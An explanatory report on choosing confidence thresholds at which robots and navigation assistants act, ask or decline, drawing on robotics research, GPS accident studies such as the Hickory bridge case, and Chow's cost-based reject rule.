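# Setting abstention thresholds for robots and navigation assistants whose wrong answers become physical actions

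## How a wrong answer becomes a physical action

An abstention threshold is the lowest confidence at which a machine acts on its own answer. Below it, the machine may stop, ask a person or hand the job over. The idea is old in statistics, where it let programs that sort or label things leave doubtful cases unsorted. It matters more now that robots take orders and navigation assistants give directions in ordinary speech, because a body or a vehicle moves in response to an AI model's answer.

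Such robots still fail often. Figure, a Californian company that builds humanoid robots, reported in September 2026 that its machines completed 56% of trials in 30 homes that were new to them (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). The chores were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and a half-made bed counted as a failure. That kind of failure is harmless, but a robot that completes the wrong task can cause harm.

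### From a spoken order to a motor command

In July 2026 Google DeepMind released a set of robot models called Gemini Robotics 2. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a humanoid that is told to "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf." The robot walks to a table, picks up the can, takes a few steps to the shelves and puts the can in its place.

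A vision-language model, which takes in pictures and words and produces words, handles conversation and planning. It combines the order with video from the robot's cameras to produce an answer that identifies the watering can and the green bin and gives fetching the can as the next step. It passes that step to a vision-language-action model, which turns pictures and words into motor control. By then the choice of can is settled, and the robot is only working out how to lift it.

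The confidence score and the threshold belong between the two models. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) proposes a decision gate there for robots that run on language models, placed before every call to one of the robot's skills. Suppose there are two cans on the table and the threshold is 0.90. If the robot's confidence that it has picked the can the user meant is 0.80, it asks which one they meant. If its confidence is 0.95, it calls the skill and the motors turn.

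Many commercial models do not expose the probabilities behind their words. Derner notes that a gate must therefore build its score another way, either by asking the model the same question several times and counting how often the answers agree, or by having the model state a probability. Neither method measures anything in the physical surroundings. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026), a dissertation on robots whose behaviour people can check, uses the example of a request to bring a red book from a table to a sofa. Several books may fit that description, so a detector can correctly identify a book and still pick the wrong one. Similarly, a high probability for a string of words does not prove that the words kept the user's meaning.

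Some confidence scores measure whether a robot's movement is likely to succeed, not whether the robot has understood the instruction. *VLAConf* (2026), for example, adds an estimate of the task's chance of success to an action model. The estimate is useful, but a robot can be almost certain to lift a can cleanly and still have picked the wrong one.

Quartey asks whether a robot understood the request, whether its action had the intended effect, and whether its internal picture of the room still matches the room. The robot can check its understanding without moving, but it has to close its gripper to find out whether a grasp worked, because sending the command doesn't show that the gripper holds the book.

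Some checks run after the robot has started to act, so they may catch a mistake only once it has had a physical effect. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a planning model that watches live video for spills, slips and misalignments, and halts a humanoid when a person comes near. When the same model had to find the moment at which something happens in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, it was off by 0.96 seconds on average, which is long enough to overfill a cup. *AVERT-VLN* (2026) adds a late check to robots that follow route instructions. A separate model judges whether the journey still fits the instruction, and when the controller accepts a verdict of "lost", it suspends the run and asks a person for guidance, but by then the robot has already gone off course.

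Halting when a person is nearby protects against collisions but does not keep the robot from using the wrong bin. Even the protection against collisions is limited, since Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes the feature as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids safety-critical uses, including any area where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably lead to death, injury or property damage. Read strictly, this might rule out a fair amount of housework. The abstention threshold is therefore the last point in this chain where catching an error causes only a delay.

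### From a route to a turn of the wheel

A navigation assistant has no motors. The person who asked for directions carries them out.

Google Maps is a current example. Daniel (2026), in *How we're reimagining Maps with Gemini*, lists its inputs: more than five million traffic updates a second, about ten million reports a day from drivers about things like roadworks and crashes, and street-level and aerial photographs that Google's Gemini models analyse for landmarks and medians. The app displays a picture on a screen and speaks an instruction such as "Go past this exit and take the next one for Illinois 43 South," and the driver steers in response.

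A navigation assistant would apply a confidence score and a threshold after choosing the route and before speaking the instruction. The spoken instruction doesn't include the score. If an exit closed last night and no one has reported it, the instruction sounds the same as it did the day before, and the driver is the only remaining check. Google (2025) makes this explicit in its terms for Maps users, who accept that actual conditions may differ from the map, that they must exercise their own judgment, and that they use the service at their own risk. This safeguard has some value because the driver can see the road ahead, but the driver has only a few seconds to object, at speed, and probably turned the assistant on because the road was unfamiliar.

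Google has extended its conversational navigation assistant to walkers and cyclists (*Gemini in navigation is now available for walking and cycling*, 2026). A walker can stop almost anywhere, so a doubtful instruction is easier to ignore. But a blind walker is much less able to check an instruction before acting on it. *From White Canes to Edge AI* (Zandi, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 108 studies, points out that satellite route guidance does not detect obstacles, so it complements the white cane but cannot replace it. A cane finds kerbs but misses low-hanging signs and cannot detect the colour of a crossing signal. To judge when to cross, the walker listens to the traffic. Zandi and colleagues add that electronic aids often overload hearing, so an assistant that talks all the time can drown out the sounds the walker needs to check its instructions.

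Sometimes a person, rather than the robot, acts on the robot's wrong answer. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, imagine an elderly person who asks a household robot whether the bathroom floor is wet. The robot has not been in the bathroom but answers that the floor is dry, and the person may walk in and fall.

### The working vocabulary

| Term | Meaning | Example |
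|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | The number the agent uses as its estimate of the chance that its answer is right | 0.80 for "this is the can she meant" |
| Threshold | The lowest confidence at which the agent acts or answers instead of declining | With a threshold of 0.90, a score of 0.80 is too low to act on |
| Abstention, or declining | Withholding an answer or action; it includes asking, refusing, stopping and handing over | The robot asks, "The metal can or the plastic one?" |
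| Fallback | What the agent does physically once it has declined | The robot stands still with its arms down until the reply comes |
| Coverage | The share of requests on which the agent acts or answers | The robot acts on 85 orders out of 100, so its coverage is 85% |
| Calibration | Agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right | Of 100 answers with a score of 0.90, about 90 turn out right |
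| Wrong action | A physical action, by a robot or by a person following advice, that rests on a wrong answer | A driver turns onto a road that closed last night |
| Needless decline | An abstention where the agent's answer or action would have been right | The robot asks which can, having already picked the right one |

Raising the threshold lowers coverage. If the score is noise, that is the only effect, but if the score is informative, the robot also takes fewer wrong actions in exchange for more needless declines.

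Researchers define abstention differently. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) defines it for robots as withholding execution, and counts a request for clarification as one form of it. Wu and colleagues treat it as the step before a question, since an agent has to recognise that it lacks evidence before it can sensibly ask for any. Derner separates asking from refusing because their downsides differ in size. The broad definition is more useful for setting a threshold because in every case the agent starts by not acting.

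An uncertain system can fall back on general guidance instead of going silent or stopping. *CANINE* (2026), a study of a robot guide dog that coaches its user, recommends that an uncertain system give generic feedback rather than specific feedback that might be wrong, and lets the user override the system's decisions. "Slow down" is less helpful than "step left", but it does less harm if the system has misjudged the scene.

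### Reasons to decline, and what cures them

Flawed requests are common. Wu and colleagues showed indoor videos to 50 volunteers and collected 500 questions people might ask a robot, of which 32.4% lacked the context needed for an answer. They sorted the gaps into five types, while Yeke and colleagues, who study robots that handle objects, use eight. Merging the two lists and adding danger from Derner's scheme gives six reasons to decline: missing evidence, an ambiguous request, a false premise, a physically impossible task, a missing capability, and danger. On both the Wu and Yeke benchmarks, current models decline far less often than they should. The reason for declining determines what the robot should do next.

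A robot can find missing evidence by looking further, if the evidence is there to see. The robot that has not visited the bathroom can go and look. An agent that answers only from stored views cannot look further, and should say so. Looking further also won't show who put the vase on the table yesterday, though someone who was at home may know.

The robot also has to check with the right sensor. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) made a simulated robot arm fail for known reasons and trained small programs to name the reason from one sensor's data at a time. When the arm could not find its target, for example because something hid it or the light was dim, a program using camera images named the cause correctly 91% of the time. When an object slipped out of the gripper, no image method did better than 55%, while force readings from the wrist and gripper gave 99%.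 Pathak and Krishna acknowledge that part of this gap comes from the simulator, which never draws weight, friction or grip strength. But those are hard to see in a real kitchen too, and a robot that keeps looking at a dropped jar may learn nothing beyond what its wrist sensor has already recorded.

A robot can resolve an ambiguous request by asking the user a question. Yeke and colleagues give two examples of such requests, an order to move "the wooden block" when several lie on the table and a request for "my favorite drink" when the robot does not know the speaker's tastes. The speaker knows the missing fact, but the robot cannot get it from its camera unless the speaker happens to be pointing. Searching instead of asking can make things worse. In one case from Wu and colleagues, the user does not specify which pillow to check, and the agent wanders around the house.

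False premises are a middle case because looking exposes them but does not make the request valid. If a robot is told to turn off a monitor that is already off and presses the power button without looking, it will turn the monitor on. An order to fetch a rubber duck that is nowhere in view has a false premise if there is no duck, but only lacks evidence if the duck is in the next room. The robot cannot tell which is true until it has searched, and it needs a limit on how long it searches before it reports back.

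A robot cannot put a keyboard into a cup or hand over a block without touching it, and neither looking nor asking will change that. The same is true when the robot lacks a capability the task requires. A robot with a camera and a gripper cannot find out whether an orange smells bad, however long it looks. Asking may produce a different request that the robot can manage, and a person can smell the orange instead.

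Most dangers are among these cases that cannot be fixed. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, mentions a box that may be too heavy to lift and a hot cup of coffee that nobody should hand to a child. Asking about a plainly unsafe order is also risky, because the robot may go ahead if the person insists, so Derner penalizes it. Some dangers do pass, and the humanoid that Hansen and Xu describe resumes work by itself once the area is clear.

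### Uncertainty is not the same as refusal

An observer might confuse a robot that refuses a harmful order with one that cannot tell which block to move, because both stand still. Yeke and colleagues separate the two cases by testing only benign orders and leaving malicious ones to other benchmarks.

Greater certainty about what the speaker wants can resolve an ambiguous instruction, but it doesn't make an unsafe one acceptable. Once the robot can tell which block the speaker meant, it should move the block. An order to give hot coffee to a toddler is already clear, and the surer the robot is of what the speaker wants, the surer it should be about refusing. A threshold based only on understanding would allow that order. Derner's gate avoids this problem by estimating the probabilities that each instruction is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, where "unsafe" includes orders from people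 with no authority to give them. Confidence then has to mean confidence that acting is right, which is a stricter standard than confidence about what the speaker meant. The threshold still applies to uncertainty about the danger itself, such as when the robot cannot tell whether the cup is hot.

### How much surer?

Intuitively, an agent should be much surer of its answer when an error would cause a physical action and not only wrong text, and there is a decent argument for this. People can reread a wrong sentence, doubt it, or delete it. Jindal and colleagues argue that when AI works through a robot or an assistive device, the potential for physical harm is direct and immediate.

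Still, physical movement is a crude guide to the stakes. Putting a watering can in the wrong bin wastes half a minute of somebody's time, while a wrong sentence about a crossing signal or a drug dose can kill even if no robot is involved. The threshold should be higher when an error would do more harm, is harder to undo, or is less likely to be caught in time. Declining to answer also has drawbacks. Nobody will keep a robot that asks about everything, and a car that stops because its software is unsure may stop in a live traffic lane. Given numerical estimates of the harm from errors and from declining, a short formula gives the threshold. Those estimates are harder to get, and accidents are an obvious place to start looking for them.

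## What accidents involving GPS directions show

Nobody keeps an official register of accidents that navigation devices contributed to. Lin, Kuehl and colleagues contacted police forces and national agencies while preparing *Understanding “Death by GPS”* (2017), but none had such a record, so they built one from news stories. Public health researchers had already used news stories to study other rare events that official figures don't separate out, such as collisions between wheelchairs and cars.

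### A record built from news stories

Lin and colleagues searched LexisNexis, a news database, for English-language stories published since 2010, which excluded early devices but included phone apps. After refining their keywords over several rounds, they had 408 relevant articles, about 41% of what the search returned. Two researchers read every article, removed opinion columns and repeat accounts of the same event, and kept 158 stories, each about a different incident.

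Two members of the team, both trained in geography and computer science, then coded each story for the incident's severity and type, the weather, the road surface, whether the driver was local, whether the story mentioned distraction, and what had gone wrong with the technology. As a check, both coded the same 40 stories. Their agreement on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and reaches 1 when two people always agree, ranged from 0.69 to 0.95 and was 0.79 for the technological cause. These scores are respectable, but they only show that the two experts read the stories similarly, and the journalists may still have been wrong about the cause.

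The 158 incidents killed 52 people, two of them children. The study's text counts 45 fatal incidents, but its table counts 44, which is the number that makes the table's categories add up to 158. Another 23 incidents caused serious injuries. The remaining 91 led to property damage, legal trouble or major inconvenience, so the term "death by GPS" does not fit most of the incidents. Crashes made up 90 of the incidents, and 51 of those involved only one vehicle. In 31 cases people got stuck, often in very remote places, and in 25 they made a long detour. Seven drivers travelled a long way on the wrong side of the road, and five trespassed.

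Collisions with buildings, walls, guardrails and low bridges make up 42% of the crashes in the corpus, but less than 2% of those in a representative sample of crashes reported to American police. Lin and colleagues warn that the two sources are not directly comparable, and local papers may be more likely to cover a striking crash, such as a lorry wedged under a bridge. Still, the gap is very wide, and it would fit with directions sending vehicles down roads that are too narrow or have too little clearance for them.

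The biggest problem with using these figures to set a threshold is that the corpus contains only failures. Nobody knows how many trips people made with navigation devices over the same years, or what share of the bad ones reached a newspaper, so nobody can work out from the corpus how often a direction is wrong or how often a wrong one hurts someone. The 28% share of incidents that were fatal is probably too high, because deaths are more likely to make the news. Lin and colleagues also point out a bias in the other direction, since when a driver dies alone, there may be no one left to explain that a device chose the road. In addition, 97% of the stories came from five English-speaking countries.

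The corpus also contains almost no reports of needless declines, because a sat-nav that avoids a usable road rarely makes the news. (Exceptions include the Scottish trunk road that Google Maps showed as closed while it was open, which Loupia (2026) covered in *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes*.) Anyone who tuned a threshold on accident reports alone would therefore keep raising it.

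The same caution applies to the study's best-known figure, that 78% of the incidents involved people from outside the area. The coders could tell whether the driver was local in only 63% of cases, so the figure describes about 100 incidents. Lin and colleagues conclude that non-locals run a substantially greater risk. They may be right, but people also use navigation more when they are away from home, as the study acknowledges, and the two explanations are hard to distinguish without trip counts. The figure is still useful for showing that most of the people who acted on a bad direction could not check it against their own memory of the place. One driver who ended up in a swamp told a reporter that she didn't know the area and "just thought it was okay".

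### Good maps with missing labels

The coders had enough detail to assign a technological cause to 120 of the 158 incidents. The table below gives their counts, and the right-hand column is this report's inference from their description of each cause.

| What went wrong | Incidents | Could a confidence threshold have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| A road's attributes were missing or wrong | 64 | Yes, if the gap or error leaves some trace in the data |
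| The spoken or drawn instruction confused the driver | 18 | Only with a separate score for whether the driver will understand |
| The route option was unclear or unsuitable | 18 | Partly, though the driver mostly needed facts about the route |
| The device picked a place with a similar name | 8 | Yes, by asking which place |
| The device put a place name in the wrong spot | 7 | Sometimes, if the match was visibly poor |
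| A road or other feature was missing or wrong | 5 | Rarely, since nothing on the map marks the gap |

A road map for routing has one layer for the position of each road and another for its attributes, such as its surface, width, speed limit and the height of the bridges over it. Faults in the attribute layer caused 64 incidents, or 53% of those with a coded cause. Of these, 30 involved physical characteristics such as surface and width, and 17 involved clearance height. The rest involved traffic rules, temporary blockages, private land, national borders, limits on bridges, and ferry lines mapped as roads.

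Few incidents involved the position layer. Missing or wrong roads and other features contributed to five, and none involved errors in locating the car, although drivers complain about such errors in studies of everyday use.

The choice of confidence score matters because in most of these accidents the device had correctly placed the car on a road that existed. A score based on the quality of the satellite fix, or on how well the map matched the ground, would have stayed high until the lorry hit the bridge. The devices did not measure the actual uncertainty, which was whether that vehicle could use that road at that time.

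Kemp's *On Death by GPS and the Search for a Safer Navigation System* applies the 53% figure to deadly events, but the figure covers incidents of every kind, most of which killed nobody. Distraction is much more prominent among the fatal incidents. It featured in 21 of them, nearly half, and Lin and colleagues found a statistically significant link between distraction and how serious an incident was. In five of the 21, the driver was using a function that the journey did not require. One of these drivers killed a cyclist while zooming in on the map.

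An abstention threshold cannot prevent accidents caused by a driver looking at the device instead of the road. The directions may be correct in such cases, and withholding more of them would not make the driver watch the road. It might even make things worse, since a device that abstains by asking a question gives the driver one more thing to look at. Lin and colleagues suggest that devices should interact less with drivers in unfamiliar areas and switch off extras such as restaurant searches until the car stops. An assistant that is uncertain about a route should therefore tell the driver before departure whenever possible.

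### What better use of the data could have prevented

The easiest error to prevent is probably that of a group of skiers who set out for La Plagne, a large resort in the French Alps, and arrived in Plagne, a town in southern France 715 km away. Their request was ambiguous, like the one about the two watering cans, and a search that returns two nearly identical names is a visible sign of doubt. The device could have asked which place they meant, which would have taken a few seconds before they left. Better map data would not have helped, since both places were on the map, and neither would a warning to drive carefully.

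The Canadian couple who drove into rural Nevada are a harder case. They picked the "shortest path" option on their device, and the route included a rarely maintained road. They were stuck for 49 days, and the husband died.

The device's route may well have been the shortest path, and its confidence in that could have been high enough to pass a 99.9% threshold. But the couple presumably wanted the shortest road that their vehicle could get along. To score that, the device would have needed to know the road's surface and upkeep, the vehicle type and the weather. Without those facts, the score for "this vehicle will get through" should have been low or unknown, and the device should have declined the road and offered a highway.

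Lin and colleagues classify this case as a matter of route preference and argue that a device should at least warn that a route may cross unsafe ground. Such a warning would have given the couple a real choice, but it requires the same data as declining to give the route, because a device can't warn about a dirt road unless its map marks the road as dirt. The problem persists. Arizona Highways describes a man who selected "avoid highways" in Google Maps for a scenic drive home to Phoenix. The app took him down remote dirt roads, and he spent two days stranded with little food or water.

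In some accidents the route was correct but the instruction was badly worded. A man driving at night came to a freeway on-ramp beside a railway line. His device told him to turn right, and he turned onto the rails. Ten kilometres later a train destroyed the car, though he had jumped out in time. In another case a woman followed an instruction to take the first left at a roundabout. The first left was a freeway exit ramp, and the first legal left came after it. She drove up the ramp against the traffic and died.

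With a confidence threshold on the route alone, the device would still have given directions on both trips, because both routes were fine. The uncertainty was whether a driver in the dark would match the words to the right strip of ground. Lin and colleagues think a system could estimate this, and suggest training a model on public crash records to recognise complicated junctions from the layout of the roads, and perhaps the railways, around them. At those junctions, the device could replace the short instruction with an annotated photograph of the turn. This amounts to a second confidence score, for whether the driver will understand the instruction, with a more explicit instruction as the fallback. Silence would be a bad fallback, since a driver who hears nothing at a confusing junction still has to choose a direction.

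In the railway case, the man drove along the track for ten kilometres, so there was time to correct the mistake. Navigation devices use map matching, which moves the car's measured position onto the nearest road to smooth out small errors. Lin and colleagues suspect that this contributed to three other cases of driving on railway tracks and to some of the wrong-way drives. The satellite position may have been accurate enough to place the car a few metres to one side of the road, but the software treated the difference as noise and showed the car on the road. All of these cases happened in the evening, when it is hard for a driver to see that the screen is wrong.

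The study's remedy is close to an abstention rule. Where two lines run closer together than the usual error, the device should correct positions less aggressively. If a small mismatch persists, it should ask the driver to look around and confirm that the car is on a legal road. A steady offset in one direction over several kilometres is much better evidence than one odd reading, and takes no extra effort to collect. Drivers still seem to make this mistake. *Mazda Driver Followed Her GPS Onto Train Tracks* (Carscoops, 2026) describes a driver who brought a whole rail line to a halt.

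### The bridge in Hickory

On the rainy night of 30 September 2022, Philip Paxson was driving home from a child's birthday party in Hickory, North Carolina, through a neighbourhood he didn't know well. According to his family's lawsuit, Google Maps directed him over a bridge that had collapsed in 2013. His car went off the edge and fell about 20 feet, and he drowned. Fortune (2023) reported that state troopers found no barriers or warning signs. No local or state body maintained the bridge, and the developer's company had dissolved.

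In September 2023, the family sued Google, along with the people and companies it holds responsible for the land and the bridge. The case matters for thresholds because the family alleges that Google had been warned. In September 2020, a resident used the app's "suggest an edit" function to report that it was sending drivers over the collapsed bridge. An email from Google that November confirmed that the company had her report and was reviewing it. The family alleges that nothing further happened. Google's spokesperson told the Associated Press (Schoenbaum) that the company aims to provide accurate routes and was reviewing the suit. The family's lawyers say in Saltz Mongeluzzi Bendesky's *Lawsuit filed against Google, Private Road Owners* (2023) that the app still showed the bridge as passable after Google had learned of the death. These are one side's claims, but the emails are documentary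 evidence that a warning had reached the map's owner, and the most specific such evidence in any of these cases.

A single report like that should lower a confidence score sharply. Suppose, using invented figures, that one small bridge in 10,000 is out at any time, that residents report half of those, and that one sound bridge in 100,000 is falsely reported as out. Among a million bridges, 100 are out and 50 of those are reported, as are about 10 sound ones. A reported bridge is therefore out five times in six, so the report lowers the chance that a driver can cross it from 99.99% to about 17%.

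False reports may be far more common than that. If they were a hundred times as common, 1,000 sound bridges would be reported as out, along with the 50 that really are. A reported bridge would then have about a 95% chance of being passable. That might be enough certainty to recommend a restaurant, but it is far too little to send someone over a possible 20-foot drop at night when another road would take only a few more minutes. The company can route drivers around the bridge while someone checks, even if it thinks the report is probably false.

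In their complaint, the family also faults Google for not using its traffic data, which they argue would have shown that no one had driven across the bridge since 2013. Traffic data is weaker evidence than a report, because many sound back roads are rarely used. But zero crossings in nine years on a road that an app keeps recommending is unusual enough to justify lowering the score.

In November 2024, three men died in a similar way in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh when their car went off a bridge that floods had partly destroyed. Police believed they had been following Google Maps. As in Hickory, the people responsible for the bridge were partly to blame, because a barrier across the road would have stopped the car whatever the map showed.

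Collapsed bridges are not typical of these accidents, though they deserve the attention they get. Lin and colleagues attributed 30 incidents to road surfaces, widths and similar features, but only three to temporary blockages and two to limits on bridges. A company that dealt only with reports of washed-out bridges would miss most of the problems in that corpus.

### When the main road closes

On 19 November 2023 a dust storm shut Interstate 15, the main road from Las Vegas to Southern California, in both directions. Many people were driving home from a Formula 1 race. Google Maps offered some of them an alternative route, and a line of cars followed it onto what Gizmodo Australia describes as an off-road trail leading deeper into the desert. *Google Maps les envoie en plein désert, 5 000 dollars de dégâts* (Pujol, 2026) gives the damage as $5,000 in its headline. Google apologised and stopped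 recommending the route.

A map could have recorded the track's surface in advance. Once cars were on the detour, their movements were also evidence of a problem. Drivers were moving at two or three miles an hour on part of it, according to a column in the Pacific Coast Business Times (2025), and almost all of them were turning back. The columnist reasonably asks why Google, which collects data from each user of the app, did not notice that nobody was getting through. Slow traffic alone looks like congestion, which is normal on a popular detour. But a few dozen cars entering and leaving at the same end ought to be enough to withdraw the suggestion. The first few drivers would still have been stuck, so this check limits the damage but does not replace recording the surface in the map.

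Detours have also stranded drivers in snow. After heavy snow closed the road between Grand Canyon Village and the park's east entrance, at least four vehicles carrying tourists got stuck on a forest road. Rescuers had to fetch 45 people from one of them, a tour bus. The driver said his GPS unit had recommended the forest road, according to the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Don’t let GPS, navigation apps replace common sense*.

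In both cases, the router recommended a bad road because a good one had closed. It would never have chosen the track on a normal day, so there was little traffic data about it and little reason for anyone to check its attributes. The bad weather that closed the highway had probably made the track worse too. A confidence score based on the system's usual performance would be misleading on such a day. A sensible system would lower its score for any road it recommends only because another has closed, and might tell drivers to wait.

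Sheriffs have made similar complaints for years. After a rescue in 2020, the sheriff's office in Yavapai County, Arizona, reminded travellers that a GPS may give the shortest route without giving the road conditions, Sedona.biz reported. An Arizona sheriff also warned about Google Maps in the summer of 2026, according to Pujol. In one day, deputies in Sweetwater County, Wyoming, rescued nine people whose navigation systems had led them onto unmaintained seasonal dirt roads, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Google Maps Still Sending Drivers To Unmaintained Dirt Roads During Blizzards* (2023). The newspaper had covered the problem seven months earlier.

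Mismatches between road and vehicle are just as persistent. In Cowboy State Daily's *German Tourists Get Stuck In Bighorns After Following Google Maps* (2026), two visitors burst two tyres on a backcountry road in Wyoming when they could have taken a US highway. The owner of a local towing company said they shouldn't have been on that road in that car. These stories show that the main cause in the 2017 study is still stranding people, but they can't show whether such accidents have become rarer per trip since then.

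Conversational assistants have now been involved in incidents too. Three novice hikers from Roseville, California, had to be rescued from Mount Shasta after using Google's Gemini to help plan their trip (Williams, 2026, *Hikers who used AI to plan trip had to be rescued*). Unless a chatbot draws on a map with attributes, its route advice is based on even less information than a routing program's, but it can sound just as sure.

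### Leaving doubtful roads out

Lin and colleagues argue that map companies have been adding roads faster than they add the data needed for safe routing. They propose that companies should perhaps not add a road segment until they have good data on a core set of attributes, including at least the type of road, such as dirt or asphalt, and the clearance height.

This is a form of abstention, though they don't call it that. The router excludes any segment that is missing the data needed to assess it and uses the next-best road with complete data instead. Coverage falls because some trips get longer and some places at the end of an unlabelled track get no route at all. The rule checks only whether an entry exists, so nobody has to estimate a probability and an overconfident model can't affect the result.

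The rule would have prevented at most 47 of the 120 incidents with a known cause (39%), which is the number that involved surface, width or clearance problems. The study counts missing and incorrect attributes together, and the rule catches only the missing ones. It also wouldn't catch a collapsed bridge whose labels were complete and had been accurate until the collapse. Even complete data doesn't help if the router ignores the type of vehicle. Lin and colleagues found that lorries were especially prone to accidents involving attributes, and a clearance of 3.5 metres is dangerous only for vehicles taller than that. Drivers can enter their vehicle's height once, when they set up the device.

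Adding the vehicle type to the rule also means fewer people lose a usable route, because the device can keep a rough country road open to off-road vehicles while closing it to ordinary saloons. The rule can also be stricter in bad weather. In the corpus, people got stranded more often than chance would predict on dirt roads and in severe weather. Lin and colleagues suggest, for example, that a router might keep saloons off dirt roads after 20 cm of rain in a day. After 20 cm of snow that hasn't melted, it might keep them on the main roads, which ploughs clear first.

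Collecting the missing attributes would be better than avoiding the roads, but it is slow. In *Understanding and Mitigating New Risks in Location-Aware Technologies*, Lin (2021) tried to predict them instead. He used data from Croatia, Greece, Slovenia and the Netherlands to build a low-cost classifier that estimates how dangerous a road is from features in OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers edit. He then sampled routes in Croatia and counted a route as unsafe if high-risk segments made up more than a set share of it, such as 10%. This comes closer to a true threshold, because a router can compare a graded estimate with a cut-off and move the cut-off as the stakes change. However, the OpenStreetMap features also have gaps, which differ from country to country, so predictions may be least reliable on the roads with the least recorded data.

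Device makers have mostly relied on a simpler measure, a general reminder to pay attention that appears when the device starts. Lin and colleagues dismiss such blanket warnings as ineffective, based on earlier guidance about error messages. They did not test the claim, and a corpus of accidents could not settle it, since it leaves out drivers who heeded the warning and avoided an accident. Their reasoning is still sound, because a message that appears on every trip gives drivers no information about the risk of the current one, and people learn to dismiss it.

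Specific warnings carry information, but they don't always work either. A rescuer quoted in East Oregonian's *Phone failure* always asks the drivers he pulls out why they kept going in deepening snow, in some cases after passing a warning sign. By then, the driver's screen shows a way through, and turning around means a long drive back. Carbon County, Wyoming, tried signs that read "Your GPS is wrong", and also closed the roads and built fences across them. A router that leaves out such a road also keeps drivers off it, and does so before they leave the highway.

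## Deriving the threshold from the costs of errors

Accident reports show how much harm a wrong direction can do. To decide how sure a device should be before it gives one, a designer also has to weigh that harm against the consequences of declining. C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, made this comparison in 1957 for machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents. Poor printing and electrical noise left some characters doubtful, and Chow worked out when a machine should reject a character instead of guessing. A rejected character went for another scan or to a human inspector, much as an unsure robot might look again or ask. Chow published a second paper in 1970, and *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (Agrawala, 1977) reprints both.

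### Chow's rule

Suppose an agent has one candidate answer, which is right with probability p. Let Cc be the cost of a correct action, Cw the cost of a wrong one and Ca the cost of declining. All three must use the same unit, such as seconds or money.

If the agent acts, it pays Cc with probability p and Cw with probability 1 − p. Its expected cost, meaning the average over many such cases, is

p × Cc + (1 − p) × Cw

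If it declines, it pays Ca. Acting is therefore cheaper when

p × Cc + (1 − p) × Cw < Ca

Collecting the terms that contain p gives

Cw − Ca < p × (Cw − Cc)

A wrong action costs more than a correct one, so Cw − Cc is positive and both sides can be divided by it:

p > (Cw − Ca) / (Cw − Cc)

The fraction on the right is the threshold. Chow's 1957 paper contains the same fraction in different notation. His 1970 paper uses one minus the fraction, which is the largest chance of error the machine should accept.

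If a correct action costs nothing, declining costs 1, and a wrong action costs Cw, the threshold becomes 1 − 1/Cw. The threshold is 0.5 when Cw is 2, 0.9 when it is 10, and 0.999 when it is 1,000. Raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.999 cuts the highest allowed chance of error from one in ten to one in a thousand.

Suppose the robot with two watering cans wastes 30 seconds if it fetches the wrong one, and asking a question takes three seconds. The ratio is ten, so the threshold is 0.90. At a confidence of 0.80, acting without asking wastes six seconds on average, which is longer than the question takes, so the robot should ask. At 0.95, the average falls to 1.5 seconds, so the robot should fetch the can without asking.

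The same rule can be written as odds. Compared with declining, a correct action saves Ca − Cc and a wrong one adds Cw − Ca. If a correct action costs 0, declining costs 1 and a wrong action costs 10, acting saves 1 or adds 9, so the agent needs odds of better than nine to one that the action is correct. Test designers can use the same odds to score an agent against a stated confidence target.

Cw is the average cost of everything that might follow a wrong answer. Suppose, using invented costs, that a detour costs 1, a death costs 1,000,000, and one in 10,000 drivers sent to a collapsed bridge like the one in Hickory fails to see the gap. If we ignore the time the other drivers lose in turning back, Cw is 100 and the threshold is 0.99. An ordinary small bridge with a 99.99% chance of being passable is well above that threshold. A bridge that a resident has reported as out is below it, even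 if false reports are so common that the bridge is 95% likely to be sound. On a rainy night with no barriers, perhaps one driver in 100 would fail to see the gap. Cw then rises to 10,000 and the threshold to 0.9999, so even the ordinary bridge has the same expected cost as the detour.

### What a higher threshold buys

Raising a threshold slightly above 0.90 makes the agent decline cases it is about 90% likely to get right. For every ten additional cases it declines, it prevents about one wrong action and needlessly withholds about nine correct ones. At a threshold of 0.999, preventing one wrong action takes about a thousand additional declines. Chow's 1970 paper proves this relationship in general and notes that removing the last few errors usually requires excessive rejection.

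The threshold also limits how often the agent can be wrong. Chow proved that wrong answers, as a share of all requests, cannot exceed (1 − threshold) × coverage, where coverage is the share of requests the agent acts on. An agent with a threshold of 0.90 that acts on 85% of requests will take at most 8.5 wrong actions per 100 requests. It will usually take far fewer, because many of the answers it acts on have a confidence well above 0.90.

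An engineer can calculate the error rate without checking any answers. Each small rise in the threshold makes the system decline a few more cases, and the confidence at that point gives the share of those cases that would have been errors. Adding up these errors over the whole range of thresholds gives the total. Chow valued this method because people had to inspect the documents to find errors, while a machine could count the cases it declined.

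All of this assumes that p is the true probability. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) reports that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each kind of answer instead. However, an agent's score only has to fall on the correct side of the threshold. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues point out in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2021) that with a threshold of 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

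### When declining never pays

If declining is at least as bad as taking a wrong action, the threshold is zero or lower and the agent should always act. A driverless car that can't tell which of two motorway exits it needs may be in this position. Taking the wrong exit adds ten minutes to the trip, whereas stopping in a live lane to wait for help could kill someone.

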